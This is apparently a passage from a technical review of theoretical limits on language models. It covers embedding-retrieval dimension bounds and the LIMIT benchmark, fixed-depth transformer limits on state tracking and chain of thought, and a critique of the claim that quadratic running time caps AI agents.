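| 128 | 25,219 | 1.320 |
| 256 | 21,773 | 1.008 |
| 512 | 14,881 | 0.733 |
| 768 | 7,989 | 0.652 |
| 1,024 | 1,097 | 0.586 |

The narrower students did worse, as the theory predicts. The theory also predicts almost no difference from lost features for the student as wide as the teacher, but that student had a difference of 0.586. Sarkar and Deka treat the 0.586 as a baseline that does not depend on width. With this baseline and a fitted scaling factor, their formula matches the results closely, but five data points are a weak test. Insufficient training may explain part of the difference, since 10,000 extra steps reduced the narrowest student's loss by 2.8 percent.

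All five students were also narrower than 1,065, so the experiment couldn't reveal a change at that width. Sarkar and Deka fitted a smooth curve to the same results, and it matched them at least as well. Extending the curve to a width of 2,048 gives a difference of about 0.45, whereas their theory predicts no further gain beyond the critical width. Testing a student of width 2,048 would help decide between the curve and the theory.

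The figure of 1,065 is uncertain. It assumes a constant factor of 1, but the theory of sparse recovery establishes only how the required width grows. A factor of 2 would give 2,130. The number of features also depends on the autoencoder, which had 32,768 slots and could find no more features than that. The capacity formula fails when features are not sparse. As the share of active features approaches 100 percent, the formula's limit on features per coordinate goes to infinity, although Sarkar and Deka state that the limit should be 1.

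Sarkar and Deka also tested whether the students could still represent six broad properties of a text, such as whether it was in French or contained computer code. A linear readout could detect all six even at a width of 128, and its accuracy differed from the teacher's by an average of only 1.27 percentage points. They infer that the narrow students lost thousands of fine distinctions, each of which contributed very little to the loss.

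## Why one vector per document cannot serve every query

A model that looks facts up instead of storing them needs a search system that finds the right documents. Many search systems use *embeddings*. A neural network turns each document into one vector in advance, and the system stores these vectors. When a query arrives, the network turns it into a vector too, and the system returns the documents whose vectors have the largest dot products with it. (A dot product multiplies matching coordinates and adds up the results.)

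Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* that no system with one vector per document can serve every query, because the number of coordinates in each vector, d, limits which sets of documents can rank highest. A collection of n documents has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and a user might ask for any of them. Weller and colleagues expect the problem to get worse as queries combine unrelated documents, as in "Novels from 1849 or George Sand novels".

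### Sets that no query can return

If each document is a vector with two coordinates and all the vectors have the same length, the documents are points on a circle, and the two best matches for any query are neighbors. A circle of 46 documents has 46 neighboring pairs, but there are 1,035 possible pairs. No query can return any of the other 989 pairs as its top two results, regardless of training.

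Adding coordinates lets queries retrieve more sets of documents, but any large enough collection still contains sets that no query can rank first. By Radon's theorem, any d + 2 points in d dimensions can be split into two groups whose convex hulls (the smallest convex regions that contain them) overlap. For the corners of a square, the groups are the two pairs of opposite corners, whose diagonals cross. A query's dot product with a point is linear in the point's coordinates, so if every document in one group scored higher than every document in the other, a point in the overlap would need a score higher than its own, which is impossible. With 4,096 coordinates, about the most that current embedding models use, any 4,098 documents therefore include a group that no query can rank above the rest.

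That group may contain thousands of documents, so the theorem doesn't rule out a system that handles every pair. The first version of Weller and colleagues' paper used a more detailed measure called *sign rank*. It is defined for a table with a row for each query and a column for each document, with + for relevant and − for irrelevant. The sign rank is the lowest rank (number of linearly independent rows) of any table of real numbers with those signs. The dot products from a system with d coordinates form a table of rank at most d. Weller and colleagues prove that the number of coordinates needed to rank every relevant document above every irrelevant one is either the sign rank or one less.

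For three documents and a query for each pair, the table is:

| Query | Document 1 | Document 2 | Document 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | + | + | − |
| 1 and 3 | + | − | + |
| 2 and 3 | − | + | + |

Replacing each + with 1 and each − with −2 gives three rows that add up to zero. Any two of them determine the third, so the rank is 2. A table of rank 1 can't have these signs, because its rows are multiples of a single row, so any two rows would have identical or opposite signs. The sign rank is therefore 2, and the system needs one or two coordinates. One is too few, because it places the documents on a line, where a query can return the first two or the last two but never the outer two without the middle one.

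Some tables have a very high sign rank, so for any d there are sets of queries that defeat the system. But the table of all pairs isn't one of them. Four coordinates are enough for every pair, however large the collection. To see this, number the documents t = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and give each one the vector (t, t², t³, t⁴). For a query that asks for documents a and b, choose a query vector that ranks documents by

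−(t − a)²(t − b)².

The score −(t − a)²(t − b)², where t is a document's number, is zero for documents a and b and negative for every other document. Multiplying it out gives a weighted sum of t, t², t³ and t⁴, which a dot product can compute, plus a constant that doesn't affect the ranking. If the relevant documents are 2 and 5, documents 3 and 4 each score −4 and document 1 scores −16.

The same method uses 2k coordinates to handle every set of k documents. Noga Alon, Peter Frankl and Vojtěch Rödl proved in 1985 that the sign rank depends on k, not on the size of the collection. Weller and colleagues acknowledge this in the current version of their paper, where the sign-rank proof is now in an appendix.

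### The cost of a margin

The four-coordinate method is useless in practice because the differences in score are too small. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a closely related construction with vectors of length 1. For a million documents, its formula guarantees a margin of only about 4 × 10⁻²⁶, which rounding errors would wipe out.

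The main theorem of Weller and colleagues now requires the lowest-scoring relevant document to beat the highest-scoring irrelevant one by at least 2γ, with all vectors of length 1. Take two different sets, S and T, with a document i that is only in S and a document j that is only in T. The query for S scores i at least 2γ above j, and the query for T does the reverse. Since i and j are at most 2 apart, the two query vectors must be at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around the query vectors then don't overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius 1 + γ. Volume in d dimensions grows as the dth power of the radius, so

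number of sets ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d.

With γ = 0.1, serving every pair in a collection of a million documents takes at least 12 coordinates, and a collection of 100 billion takes at least 21. The number of pairs grows quadratically with the size of the collection, but the number of query vectors that fit grows exponentially with the number of coordinates, d, so the lower bound on d rises only logarithmically as the collection grows.

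The bound is higher for larger sets. Assuming a margin of 0.1, Weller and colleagues calculate that returning every possible set of 100 documents from a million takes at least 425 coordinates, and every set of 1,000 takes at least 3,296. However, Bangachev and colleagues show that the best possible margin for sets of k documents is about 1/(2√k) in any number of dimensions. For k = 100 that is about 0.05, so no number of coordinates can achieve the assumed margin. They also prove that coming within a constant factor of the best margin for n documents takes on the order of k log(n/k) coordinates, the same expression as for recovering k active features by sparse optimization. For small sets, then, developers can meet the dimension requirement with relatively few coordinates, even as the collection grows.

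### Vectors without text

These bounds don't show whether training can find suitable vectors. Weller and colleagues tested this without any text. They created a vector for each document and a query vector for each pair of documents, then adjusted all the vectors directly to fit the test answers. No real embedding model has this much freedom. For each vector dimension, they increased the number of documents until training no longer got every pair right, and that number is the *breaking point*.

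| Coordinates | Breaking point (documents) |
|---|---|
| 4 | 10 |
| 10 | 36 |
| 20 | 120 |
| 30 | 261 |
| 45 | 626 |

A cubic curve fits these results closely. Extrapolated to 1,024 coordinates, it gives a limit of 4 million documents, and at 4,096 coordinates the limit is 250 million. Weller and colleagues conclude that even the largest embeddings can't represent every pair of documents in a web-scale collection.

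The extrapolation covers a ninetyfold increase in dimension, but a more serious problem is that training with four coordinates failed at 10 documents, even though four can in principle handle any number. Bangachev and colleagues repeated the experiment with two loss functions. InfoNCE, which Weller and colleagues had used, divides a query's total score among the documents. It again needed more coordinates as the collection grew. The sigmoid loss, which treats each query-document pair as a separate yes-or-no question, succeeded with about five coordinates almost regardless of collection size and produced larger margins.

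The breaking points therefore depend more on the training method than on the dimension. They may still matter for text search. According to Weller and colleagues, developers almost never use the sigmoid loss there because it performs worse.

### The LIMIT dataset

Weller and colleagues also turned the theorem into a test for real models. Each of the 50,000 documents in their LIMIT dataset lists things that a fictional person likes, as in "Jon Durben likes Quokkas and Apples." Each of the 1,000 queries, such as "Who likes Quokkas?", has two correct documents. All the answers come from the same 46 documents, and the queries cover nearly all of the 1,035 possible pairs of these documents. A smaller version of the dataset contains only those 46.

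The scores below give *recall*, the percentage of correct documents that appear among the first 2 or the first 100 results.

| System | Coordinates | First 2 of 50,000 | First 100 of 50,000 | First 2 of 46 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promptriever | 4,096 | 3.0 | 18.9 | 54.3 |
| GritLM | 4,096 | 2.4 | 12.9 | 38.4 |
| Gemini Embedding | 3,072 | 1.6 | 10.0 | 33.7 |
| E5-Mistral | 4,096 | 1.3 | 8.3 | 29.5 |
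| Qwen3 Embedding | 4,096 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 19.0 |
| Snowflake Arctic | 1,024 | 0.4 | 3.3 | 19.4 |
| GTE-ModernColBERT | one vector per token | 23.1 | 54.8 | 83.5 |
| BM25 | one per word | 85.7 | 93.6 | 97.8 |

BM25, a method from the 1990s, scores documents by the query words they contain and gives rare words more weight. In effect, it has a coordinate for every word in the vocabulary. It does well here because the queries and documents use the same words. When Weller and colleagues replaced the items in the small version with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", BM25's score fell by more than 89 percent, below the scores of most of the embedding models, while Qwen3's fell by 39 percent.

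GTE-ModernColBERT is a multi-vector model. It keeps a vector for each token, matches each query token with the most similar document token, and adds up the similarities. This takes more storage and computation than keeping one vector per document and comparing it with the query by a single dot product.

A reranker reads the query and the documents together. Weller and colleagues gave the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro all 46 documents and all 1,000 queries in one prompt, and the model answered every query correctly. Reading 50,000 documents for each query would take far too much computation, so search systems normally use rerankers only on a short list from a method that needs less. A reranker can't recover a document that isn't on that list, and on LIMIT even the top 100 results from the best single-vector model left out four-fifths of the correct documents.

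### Is the dimension to blame?

Accuracy rose with dimension. When Weller and colleagues cut Promptriever's vectors from 4,096 coordinates to 512, its recall in the first 100 results fell from 18.9 to 5.4 percent. But shortening the vectors also discards information, and Promptriever wasn't trained to work with shortened vectors.

Other results in the same paper suggest that too few dimensions didn't cause the models' poor performance. The free vectors needed only 12 coordinates to handle 46 documents. With only 32 coordinates, a language model fine-tuned on the test queries themselves found 85.5 percent of the correct documents in its first two results. Fine-tuning on similar queries about other items hardly helped, which Weller and colleagues take as evidence that unfamiliar wording wasn't the cause. It also suggests that the model fine-tuned on the test queries memorized their answers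 without learning a rule that applied to new queries.

Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, separated the two explanations. They kept each model's document vectors fixed and gave an optimizer the correct documents for each query. The optimizer then searched for a query vector that ranked those documents first. On LIMIT it found one for every query, even for a small model whose vectors have 768 coordinates. The document vectors therefore allowed perfect search, but with its own query vectors, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model found only 1.5 percent of the correct documents.

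Wikum and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen3 on 700 of the queries. It reached 100 percent on those but only 6.8 percent on the other 300, although the training data included all 46 relevant documents. GTE-ModernColBERT reached 99.8 percent on the new queries after similar training, perhaps because it can match words in the query directly to words in the document. Two other groups, led by Archish S and Zihao Wang, also concluded in 2026 that geometry is not the main difficulty in LIMIT.

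The pattern held on most of 19 other datasets, where the optimizer usually found vectors with a recall above 95 percent. The clearest exception was a collection of COVID-19 research in which a typical query has over 500 correct documents. The optimizer reached 74 percent there with Qwen3's vectors. On BRIGHT, a set of 12 search tasks that require reasoning, fine-tuned Qwen3 averaged 98 percent on training queries and 25 percent on new ones, but each task had only 53 to 135 training queries, so more data might narrow the gap.

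Learning to produce the right query vector can be hard even when a simple solution exists. Wikum and colleagues construct a search task that a small network could solve perfectly. But a learner that uses only averages over the training data, as gradient-based training does under certain conditions, needs exponentially many averages in the number of keywords to do better than chance. A learner that uses individual examples can solve the same task quickly with ordinary algebra. Wikum and colleagues describe the task as contrived, so it shows that such a barrier is possible but doesn't show that the barrier explains the LIMIT scores.

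### Which sets do people ask for?

The theorem requires the system to be able to return *every* set of documents of a given size, without mistakes. Weller and colleagues argue that existing benchmarks don't reveal the problem because they test so few sets. One of them, QUEST, has 3,357 queries over 325,000 documents. With 20 correct documents per query, there are about 7 × 10⁹¹ possible sets. But the documents in almost all of those sets have nothing in common that a person would ask about, so we can infer little from the count about how many sets a search system needs to return.

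LIMIT is also unusually dense, meaning that the answers to different queries overlap heavily. It scores 28.5 on a measure of this overlap, while four ordinary datasets score below 0.6. In the first version of their paper, Weller and colleagues built variants with the same kind of sentences but less overlap, and GritLM's recall in the first 100 results was about 50 points higher on them. The wording alone therefore can't explain models' low scores on LIMIT. Those scores had no obvious relation to scores on BEIR, a standard collection of search tasks. Of the six embedding models, Qwen3 scored best on BEIR and second-worst on LIMIT.

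More complicated requests could still run into a limit on dimension, because some relevance tables have a high sign rank. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (2026) constructs a family of these tables for which a single-vector system needs exponentially more coordinates as a parameter that sets the size of the problem grows. Weller and colleagues had suggested multi-vector models as a way around the limit but didn't prove that these models have an advantage, as *Multi-Vector Embeddings are Provably More Expressive than Single Vector Embeddings* (2026) points out. *Near-Optimal Dimension Lower Bounds for Single-Vector Embeddings of Maximum Inner Product Similarity* (2026) describes a case in which the advantage is large. To come within ε of the score from r vectors per document, a single vector needs at least (ε²r)^(c/ε) coordinates, where c is a constant. For a small ε, this soon exceeds the total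 number of coordinates in the r vectors that the single vector would replace.

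## What a transformer can compute in one pass

A model that has the right facts may still need to combine them. To find the birthday of Frédéric Chopin's father, it has to identify the father before it can retrieve his birthday. Only a limited number of such dependent steps fit into one forward pass, because the number of layers is fixed and each layer can use only what earlier layers have computed.

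### Tracking 1,024 shuffles

Suppose someone shuffles a row of five objects 1,024 times, and we want to work out the final order from the list of shuffles. The obvious method is to combine the first two shuffles into one, then combine that with the third, and so on. This takes 1,023 steps, and each step after the first depends on the result of the one before.

Combining the shuffles in pairs is faster. Two shuffles in a row have the same effect as some single shuffle, and there are only 120 ways to rearrange five objects. We can combine shuffles 1 and 2, shuffles 3 and 4, and so on, all at the same time, which leaves 512 shuffles. The next round leaves 256, and after ten rounds only one remains. This still takes 1,023 combinations, but only ten consecutive rounds. Doubling the number of shuffles adds one more round.

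Researchers call this kind of problem *state tracking*. The task is to find the final state from a starting state and a list of actions. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) gives chess moves and lines of computer code as other examples.

### Circuits of fixed depth

A *threshold gate* outputs 1 if at least a certain number of its inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. The depth of a circuit is the largest number of gates on any path from an input to the output. TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits of threshold gates can solve with the same depth for every input length n and a number of gates that grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Since a single gate can count a million inputs at once, TC⁰ includes fairly demanding problems, such as multiplying two n-digit numbers.

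In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved that TC⁰ circuits can compute anything that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can compute in one forward pass. They assume that the numbers inside the model have on the order of log n bits, which is enough to index any position in an input of length n. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the result to far higher precision than is practical. The theorem holds for every setting of the parameters, so no training method can remove this limit.

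The TC⁰ limit rules out tracking the shuffles only if TC⁰ and NC¹ are different classes, which most experts believe but nobody has proved. NC¹ contains the problems that circuits can solve if their depth grows with the logarithm of the input length and each gate has at most two inputs. In 1989 David Barrington proved that tracking shuffles of five objects is as hard as any problem in NC¹. If a fixed-depth transformer could do it for every number of shuffles, the two classes would be the same. The argument needs at least five objects, because fixed-depth circuits can track four.

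The theorem also doesn't give the number of shuffles at which a particular model would fail. Merrill and Sabharwal caution that it applies only to large enough inputs, and that a transformer may easily solve the same problem for short ones. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) adds that the bound doesn't establish why a model makes errors on finite inputs.

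Merrill and Sabharwal suggest that any equally parallel design will have similar limits. Parallel processing makes it practical to train models on huge amounts of text, so developers can't simply give it up.

### Adding layers

One remedy, based on the ten rounds of pairwise combination, is to let the number of layers grow with log n. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) proves that for n shuffles, some transformer with 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers always finds the right order, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. For 1,024 shuffles, that is 45 layers. By this method, a model with 32 layers can handle up to 64 shuffles, and one with 80 layers can handle up to 262,144.

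They also trained transformers with 6 to 24 layers on 100 million sequences of shuffles, using only the 60 rearrangements of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce. These 60 are as hard to track as the full 120. For each model, they recorded the longest sequence on which it was at least 95 percent accurate. Doubling that length took about 4.8 more layers, close to the 4 in the theorem. Their fitted line implies that 1,024 shuffles would take about 32 layers, which is consistent with the proof because it shows only that 45 are enough.

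Extra width helped much less. With six layers, each doubling of the width added about seven shuffles. At that rate, tracking 1,024 shuffles would take a width of around 4 × 10⁴⁴. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the tested widths of 128 to 1,024, but it agrees with the theory. If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, the width of a fixed-depth transformer would have to grow faster than any power of n.

The number of layers therefore limits how long an input a transformer can track state over. Every fixed model fails beyond some length, but a modest number of extra layers increases that length greatly.

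### Two lookups in a row

In *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024) found a limit on function composition that doesn't depend on any conjecture, though it covers only a single layer. For example, a prompt might list the mother of each of n people and the profession of each possible mother, then ask for the profession of John's mother. The answer requires composing two functions, "mother of" and "profession of".

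This is hard for one layer for the same reason it would be hard for three people who each had part of the prompt. Grace has the list of mothers, Faye has the list of professions, and Xavier has to answer the question. Grace and Faye can send messages to Xavier but not to each other. Grace can tell him that John's mother is Helen. Faye knows the question is about John, but not who his mother is, so she can't tell which profession Xavier needs. With n people and n possible professions, there are nⁿ possible lists, and Faye needs n log₂ n bits to send him hers. As with stored facts, fewer bits can't distinguish all the lists, so Xavier will get some questions wrong.

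An attention layer works under the same restriction. Each attention head computes a weighted average over all the tokens. The tokens in Faye's part of the prompt affect that average only through two sums, one with d numbers for their content and one with a single number for their total weight. With H heads and p bits per number, Faye's message has H(d + 1)p bits. The layer must therefore fail on some prompts if

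n log₂ n > H(d + 1)p.

For a layer with 32 heads, 128 numbers per head and 16 bits per number, the right-hand side is 66,048 bits. With more than about 5,300 people, the layer is certain to fail on some lists. On randomly chosen lists of 10,000 people, it gets at least 17 percent of questions wrong.

The layer has to compute its attention weights before it has found John's mother. A second layer could use the result of the first. Peng and colleagues point out that even one lookup can have this problem. If a prompt lists many birthplaces and ends with "where was Einstein born?", a single layer that has to answer at the last token can't use the name "Einstein" to direct its attention from that token.

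Peng and colleagues suspected that models with many layers have the same weakness, and tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard before late January 2024. One prompt said that Aya is the father of Bob, Charlie is the father of Cindy and Bob is the mother of Cindy, and asked whether Aya has a grandchild. GPT-4 correctly answered yes, Bard answered no, and GPT-3.5 answered that there was not enough information. The theorem can't explain these mistakes, because the prompt involves only four people, the models have many layers, and the researchers let them reason step by step.

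Chen, Peng and Wu (2024) extended the result to more layers in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, again without relying on a conjecture. Their task is a chain of L lookups, each of which uses the previous result. The prompt lists the lookup functions in reverse order of use. Each token in a language model can attend only to earlier ones, so the tokens describing functions applied later can't use the results of those applied first. They prove that the size of a model with L layers must grow as a power of the prompt length n to solve the task, while with L + 1 layers it need only grow as a power of log n.

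The theorem that one extra layer can make such a difference applies only to enormous prompts. The proof requires Hdp to be at most n^(1/2^(4L)), where L is the number of layers. For two layers of the size above, n would have to be at least 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ tokens. Failures may well start with much shorter prompts, but the theorem doesn't show that they do. In *Quanta Magazine*'s "Chatbot Software Begins to Face Fundamental Limitations", Peng said that larger models can solve much harder problems, but that the difficulty returns if the problems grow too.

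### Writing the steps down

A chain of thought removes the limit on consecutive steps, since each new token gets its own forward pass. To track the shuffles, the model can write down the order of the objects after each one, so each pass has to apply only one shuffle to the last order written. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) describes this as raising the number of consecutive computations from the number of layers to the number of written steps.

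Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that a slightly idealized transformer can simulate any Turing machine (a simple mathematical model of a computer) by writing one token for each of the machine's steps. If the number of tokens may grow as any fixed power of the input length n, such transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, because running the transformer that many times also takes only polynomial time. They therefore can't solve NP-hard problems with that many tokens unless some polynomial-time method exists for those problems.

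| Tokens written before the answer | What a fixed-depth transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| On the order of log n | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| On the order of n | Tracking n shuffles, and any other task that needs a fixed number of states |
| Up to a fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P |
| Unlimited | Anything a Turing machine can compute |

*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reviews these results, including the one for unlimited chains. The results in the last three rows prove only that suitable parameters exist, and training may not find them. Haotian Ye, who helped prove a related result, made the same point to Quanta Magazine.

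Long chains also take a lot of computation. If a Turing machine needs n² steps, the simulation writes n² tokens, or 100 million for an input of 10,000 tokens. Many problems may have shorter chains, but some require a minimum length. The second row of the table implies that any problem outside TC⁰ needs more than O(log n) written steps.

Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, proved higher minimum chain lengths for models in which each attention head attends to exactly one token. One of their tasks is *parity*, deciding whether a string of n bits contains an even number of 1s. If the chain were much shorter than the input, fixing some of the bits could determine every token in the chain and the answer, while leaving many bits free. But flipping any free bit changes the parity, so the chain must grow at least in proportion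 to n. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) notes that the same minimum applies to multiplication and to finding a median. Deciding whether a route exists in a loop-free network with V nodes and E one-way links takes on the order of E log V steps.

Peng and colleagues proved that a single layer needs at least on the order of √(n/(Hdp)) written steps to compose many functions in a row. But the bound has a constant factor of about 1/100, so for the layer described earlier it exceeds one step only when n is above roughly 650 million.

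### Blank tokens and repeated layers

Developers can also give a model more computation without having it write out its steps, for example by padding the input with blank tokens. Padding lets the model do more work in parallel but doesn't add consecutive steps. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) proves that fixed-depth transformers with enough padding can solve exactly the problems in TC⁰. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) finds that this result hardly depends on the type of attention or the width, but does depend on numerical precision. If the number of bits of precision stays constant as the input grows, the model can solve only the problems in AC⁰, a smaller class whose circuits can't count.

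Looping runs the same layers repeatedly, which adds consecutive steps but doesn't let a model store more facts. With padding and on the order of log n loops, a transformer can decide whether a path connects two nodes in a network, a problem that fixed-depth transformers can't solve under standard conjectures. In Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, the first round finds all pairs of nodes connected by a path of at most two links. The next round joins these paths to find pairs connected by up to four links, the round after that up to eight, and so on.

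By their formula, 32 layers are enough for a network of 128 nodes, and 80 layers are enough for one of 2.1 billion. But the method needs n³ blank tokens for n nodes, which is 2.1 million tokens for 128 nodes and about 10²⁸ for the larger network. Memory would therefore limit the size of the network long before the number of layers did.

### What training finds

The theorems about fixed depth don't establish how often a model fails. A model could get nearly every sequence of shuffles right and still not solve the problem in the strict sense. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses an earlier theorem to show that, for the 60 even shuffles, no fixed-depth circuit can do noticeably better than guessing on random sequences once they are long enough. This result also depends on the conjecture that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, because proving the result without assuming the conjecture would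 settle the conjecture.

Their experiments with small transformers matched the prediction. Models that wrote down the result after every shuffle were perfect on sequences of up to 128. When He and colleagues replaced these results with filler, accuracy dropped to between 1.5 and 1.9 percent, about the same as the 1.7 percent expected from guessing. Models that had to track the shuffles without writing anything managed about 8 shuffles with two layers, about 30 with four, and about 110 with eight. The line that Merrill and Sabharwal fitted to their own models would give only about 31 shuffles for eight layers, so the number of shuffles a model can track depends considerably on the training setup.

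The theorem does not explain some of the failures. He and colleagues also tested a different set of 60 moves, for which a fixed-depth method exists. Without a chain of thought, the trained models reached only 25 percent accuracy on sequences of 128 moves because training didn't find that method. In another test, four-layer models had to write down only some of the intermediate results. They did no better than guessing, even though four layers had been enough to track about 30 shuffles in one pass.

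Parity is another example. It is in TC⁰, and some transformer designs can compute it without a chain of thought, but Amiri and colleagues explain that training rarely finds such a solution for long strings. Because every bit affects the answer, the parameters must be set very precisely, and small changes to them ruin the result. When they trained models to write partial results, the models succeeded on strings of up to 500 bits if they wrote at least about every third partial result.

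Larger models also did badly without a chain of thought. He and colleagues described the 60 moves in words, as rotations of an object, to Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. With its full chain, the largest model got 62 percent right for four rotations and 29 percent for eight. With filler in place of the chain, no model exceeded 3 percent. The fixed-depth limit probably does not explain the low scores with filler, because small transformers tracked far more than four moves in one pass, and the Qwen3 models did just as badly on sets of moves for which a fixed-depth method exists. The limit also does not explain why all the models scored at most 7.5 percent on more than eight rotations even with their full chains. On two sets of mathematics problems, removing the chain lowered the tested models' scores by 52 to 82 percentage points, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that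 reasoning tokens do not help.

Recurrent networks, which carry a state forward from one token to the next, have an advantage in state tracking. In *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) wrote sequences of shuffles as computer code that printed the state from time to time. Suitable recurrent networks learned the task, but transformers still failed. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) offers a proof that training transformers with chains of thought can find solutions that carry over to longer inputs.

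Transformers often do well on practical tasks that seem to require state tracking. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) attributes this mainly to their ability to reread the whole input, which often lets them look up the current state instead of computing it. To find the value of a variable in a program, for example, a model may need only the last line that set it. Looking up the state doesn't work for a long series of shuffles, because each object's position depends on all the earlier shuffles.

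## The argument that quadratic running time caps AI agents

The limits on one forward pass come from the number of consecutive steps, while another argument is based on the total number of operations. In *Hallucination Stations*, Sikka and Sikka (2025) argue that a transformer performs a fixed number of operations on a prompt of a given length, so it must fail at any task that needs more. They apply this to *agents*, language models that carry out tasks with little or no supervision, and conclude that a second agent can't reliably check the first one's work either.

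### The proof

In an attention layer, every token computes a dot product with every other token. For N tokens, that makes about N² dot products, each with d multiplications, where d is the model's width. The layer's other operations take on the order of Nd² steps. Sikka and Sikka leave these out because N is currently usually much larger than d, which gives a total of about N²d operations. The prompt's content doesn't change this total. Sikka and Sikka report that Llama-3.2-3B, a small Meta model, performs exactly 109,243,372,873 operations on any 17-token prompt, whether the prompt is about renewable energy or an equation.

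The other premise is the *time-hierarchy theorem*, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965. It states that computers can solve more problems when they have more time. For example, some yes-or-no problems can be solved in n³ steps but not in n². One is to determine whether a given program, run on its own code, answers "no" within n² steps. We can solve it by simulating the program for n² steps, which takes somewhat more than n² steps because simulation adds overhead. No program that always finishes within n² steps can solve this problem, because it gives the wrong answer about itself. If it answers "yes", the correct answer is "no", and if it answers "no", the correct answer is "yes".

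From these premises, Sikka and Sikka conclude that a language model, or an agent based on one, "will unavoidably hallucinate" if its prompt of N tokens contains a task of size n, with n below N, and complexity "O(n³) or higher". Their examples include listing every string of a given length, multiplying matrices, and finding the shortest paths between all pairs of points in a network. They argue that a second agent checking the answer must fail too, because its computation is limited in the same way. If the proof were correct, no amount of training could overcome this limit.

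The paper appeared in July 2025 with a note that it was to be submitted to a conference. It drew little notice until Wired featured it in January 2026. Vishal Sikka, a former chief technology officer of the software company SAP and Varin Sikka's father, told Wired that "there is no way they can be reliable". Futurism described the paper as a claimed mathematical proof of a fairly low ceiling, and noted that it had not been peer reviewed. But Sikka also told Wired that "you can build components around LLMs that overcome those limitations", and the paper accepts that several models working together can do more than a single model can. These concessions are hard to reconcile with a theorem that covers agents, since an agent normally runs a model many times and can often use other software.

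### One pass or a whole answer

The limit of N²d operations applies to one forward pass, which produces one token. An answer may contain thousands of tokens, each produced by its own pass. A commenter on the programming forum Lobsters, hwayne, compared the proof to arguing that a processor can't sort a list because it does only a fixed amount of work per clock cycle.

For Llama-3.2-3B, each additional token takes at least 6.4 billion operations. A 10,000-token answer therefore takes more than 64 trillion operations, almost 600 times the number measured for the 17-token prompt. The extra passes through the model can help even when the tokens carry no information. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which strings of dots worked in place of a readable chain of thought.

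Sikka and Sikka doubt that reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer, escape the limit. They argue that each pass still has the same bounded complexity, and that a single step of the task may need more. But a program can break any computation into steps that each read and change only a few symbols. Their better argument is that a model is often allowed to write far fewer tokens than the task requires.

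Merrill and Sabharwal give bounds that include those tokens. A transformer can simulate a Turing machine by writing one token per step, and a Turing machine can reproduce the transformer's work in about t² + n² steps, ignoring logarithmic factors, where t is the number of tokens the transformer writes and n is the input length. A problem that requires n³ steps on a Turing machine therefore takes at least about n^1.5 tokens, and n³ tokens are always enough. For n = 1,000, the requirement is between about 32,000 and a billion tokens. The formulas leave out constant factors, which are large when a single pass involves billions of operations, so these figures show how the requirement grows but don't predict where a real model would fail.

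### Whether a given task is too hard

The time-hierarchy theorem implies that some problems need more than n² steps, but not that matrix multiplication is one of them. The schoolbook method for two n × n matrices takes about n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes on the order of n^2.81, and the number grows even more slowly with later methods. Nobody knows the minimum, so the argument lacks the lower bound it needs.

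Listing all strings of length k takes at least as long as writing out the list. With two tokens to choose from, there are 2¹⁰⁰ strings of length 100. Calculating that number takes only eight multiplications, six of which are squarings, but Sikka and Sikka claim that a model can't do this either.

The proof also fails by its own arithmetic. If n is smaller than N and no larger than d, then n³ is smaller than N²d, so a cubic task fits within the budget. Matrix multiplication fits at any size if the prompt contains the matrices. Two n × n matrices have 2n² entries, so N is at least 2n² and the budget is at least 4n⁴d. For n = 100 and Llama-3.2-3B's width of 3,072, the budget is over a trillion operations, while the schoolbook method takes about two million. The model therefore has enough operations to multiply the matrices, though it may still get the answer wrong.

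Sikka and Sikka argue that a model fails on matrices whose dimensions exceed the size of its vocabulary. Llama-3.2-3B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so two such matrices would contain about 33 billion numbers, but the model accepts prompts of only up to 128,000 tokens.

The theorem is weaker than it sounds because the paper's definition of hallucination includes correct answers that a model reaches without carrying out the specified computation. Suppose a prompt tells a model to add the numbers from 1 to 1,000,000 one at a time. A model that uses the formula n(n + 1)/2 and gives the correct total, 500,000,500,000, has not followed the instructions, but few users would call the answer a hallucination. The proof also does not rule out a model replying that a task is too long to complete.

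### The measured operations

The 109,243,372,873 operations for 17 tokens come to about 6.4 billion per token. Llama-3.2-3B has 3.2 billion parameters, and a forward pass uses each one in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token. The measured total is therefore almost exactly twice the number of parameters times the number of tokens, which grows linearly with the length of the prompt.

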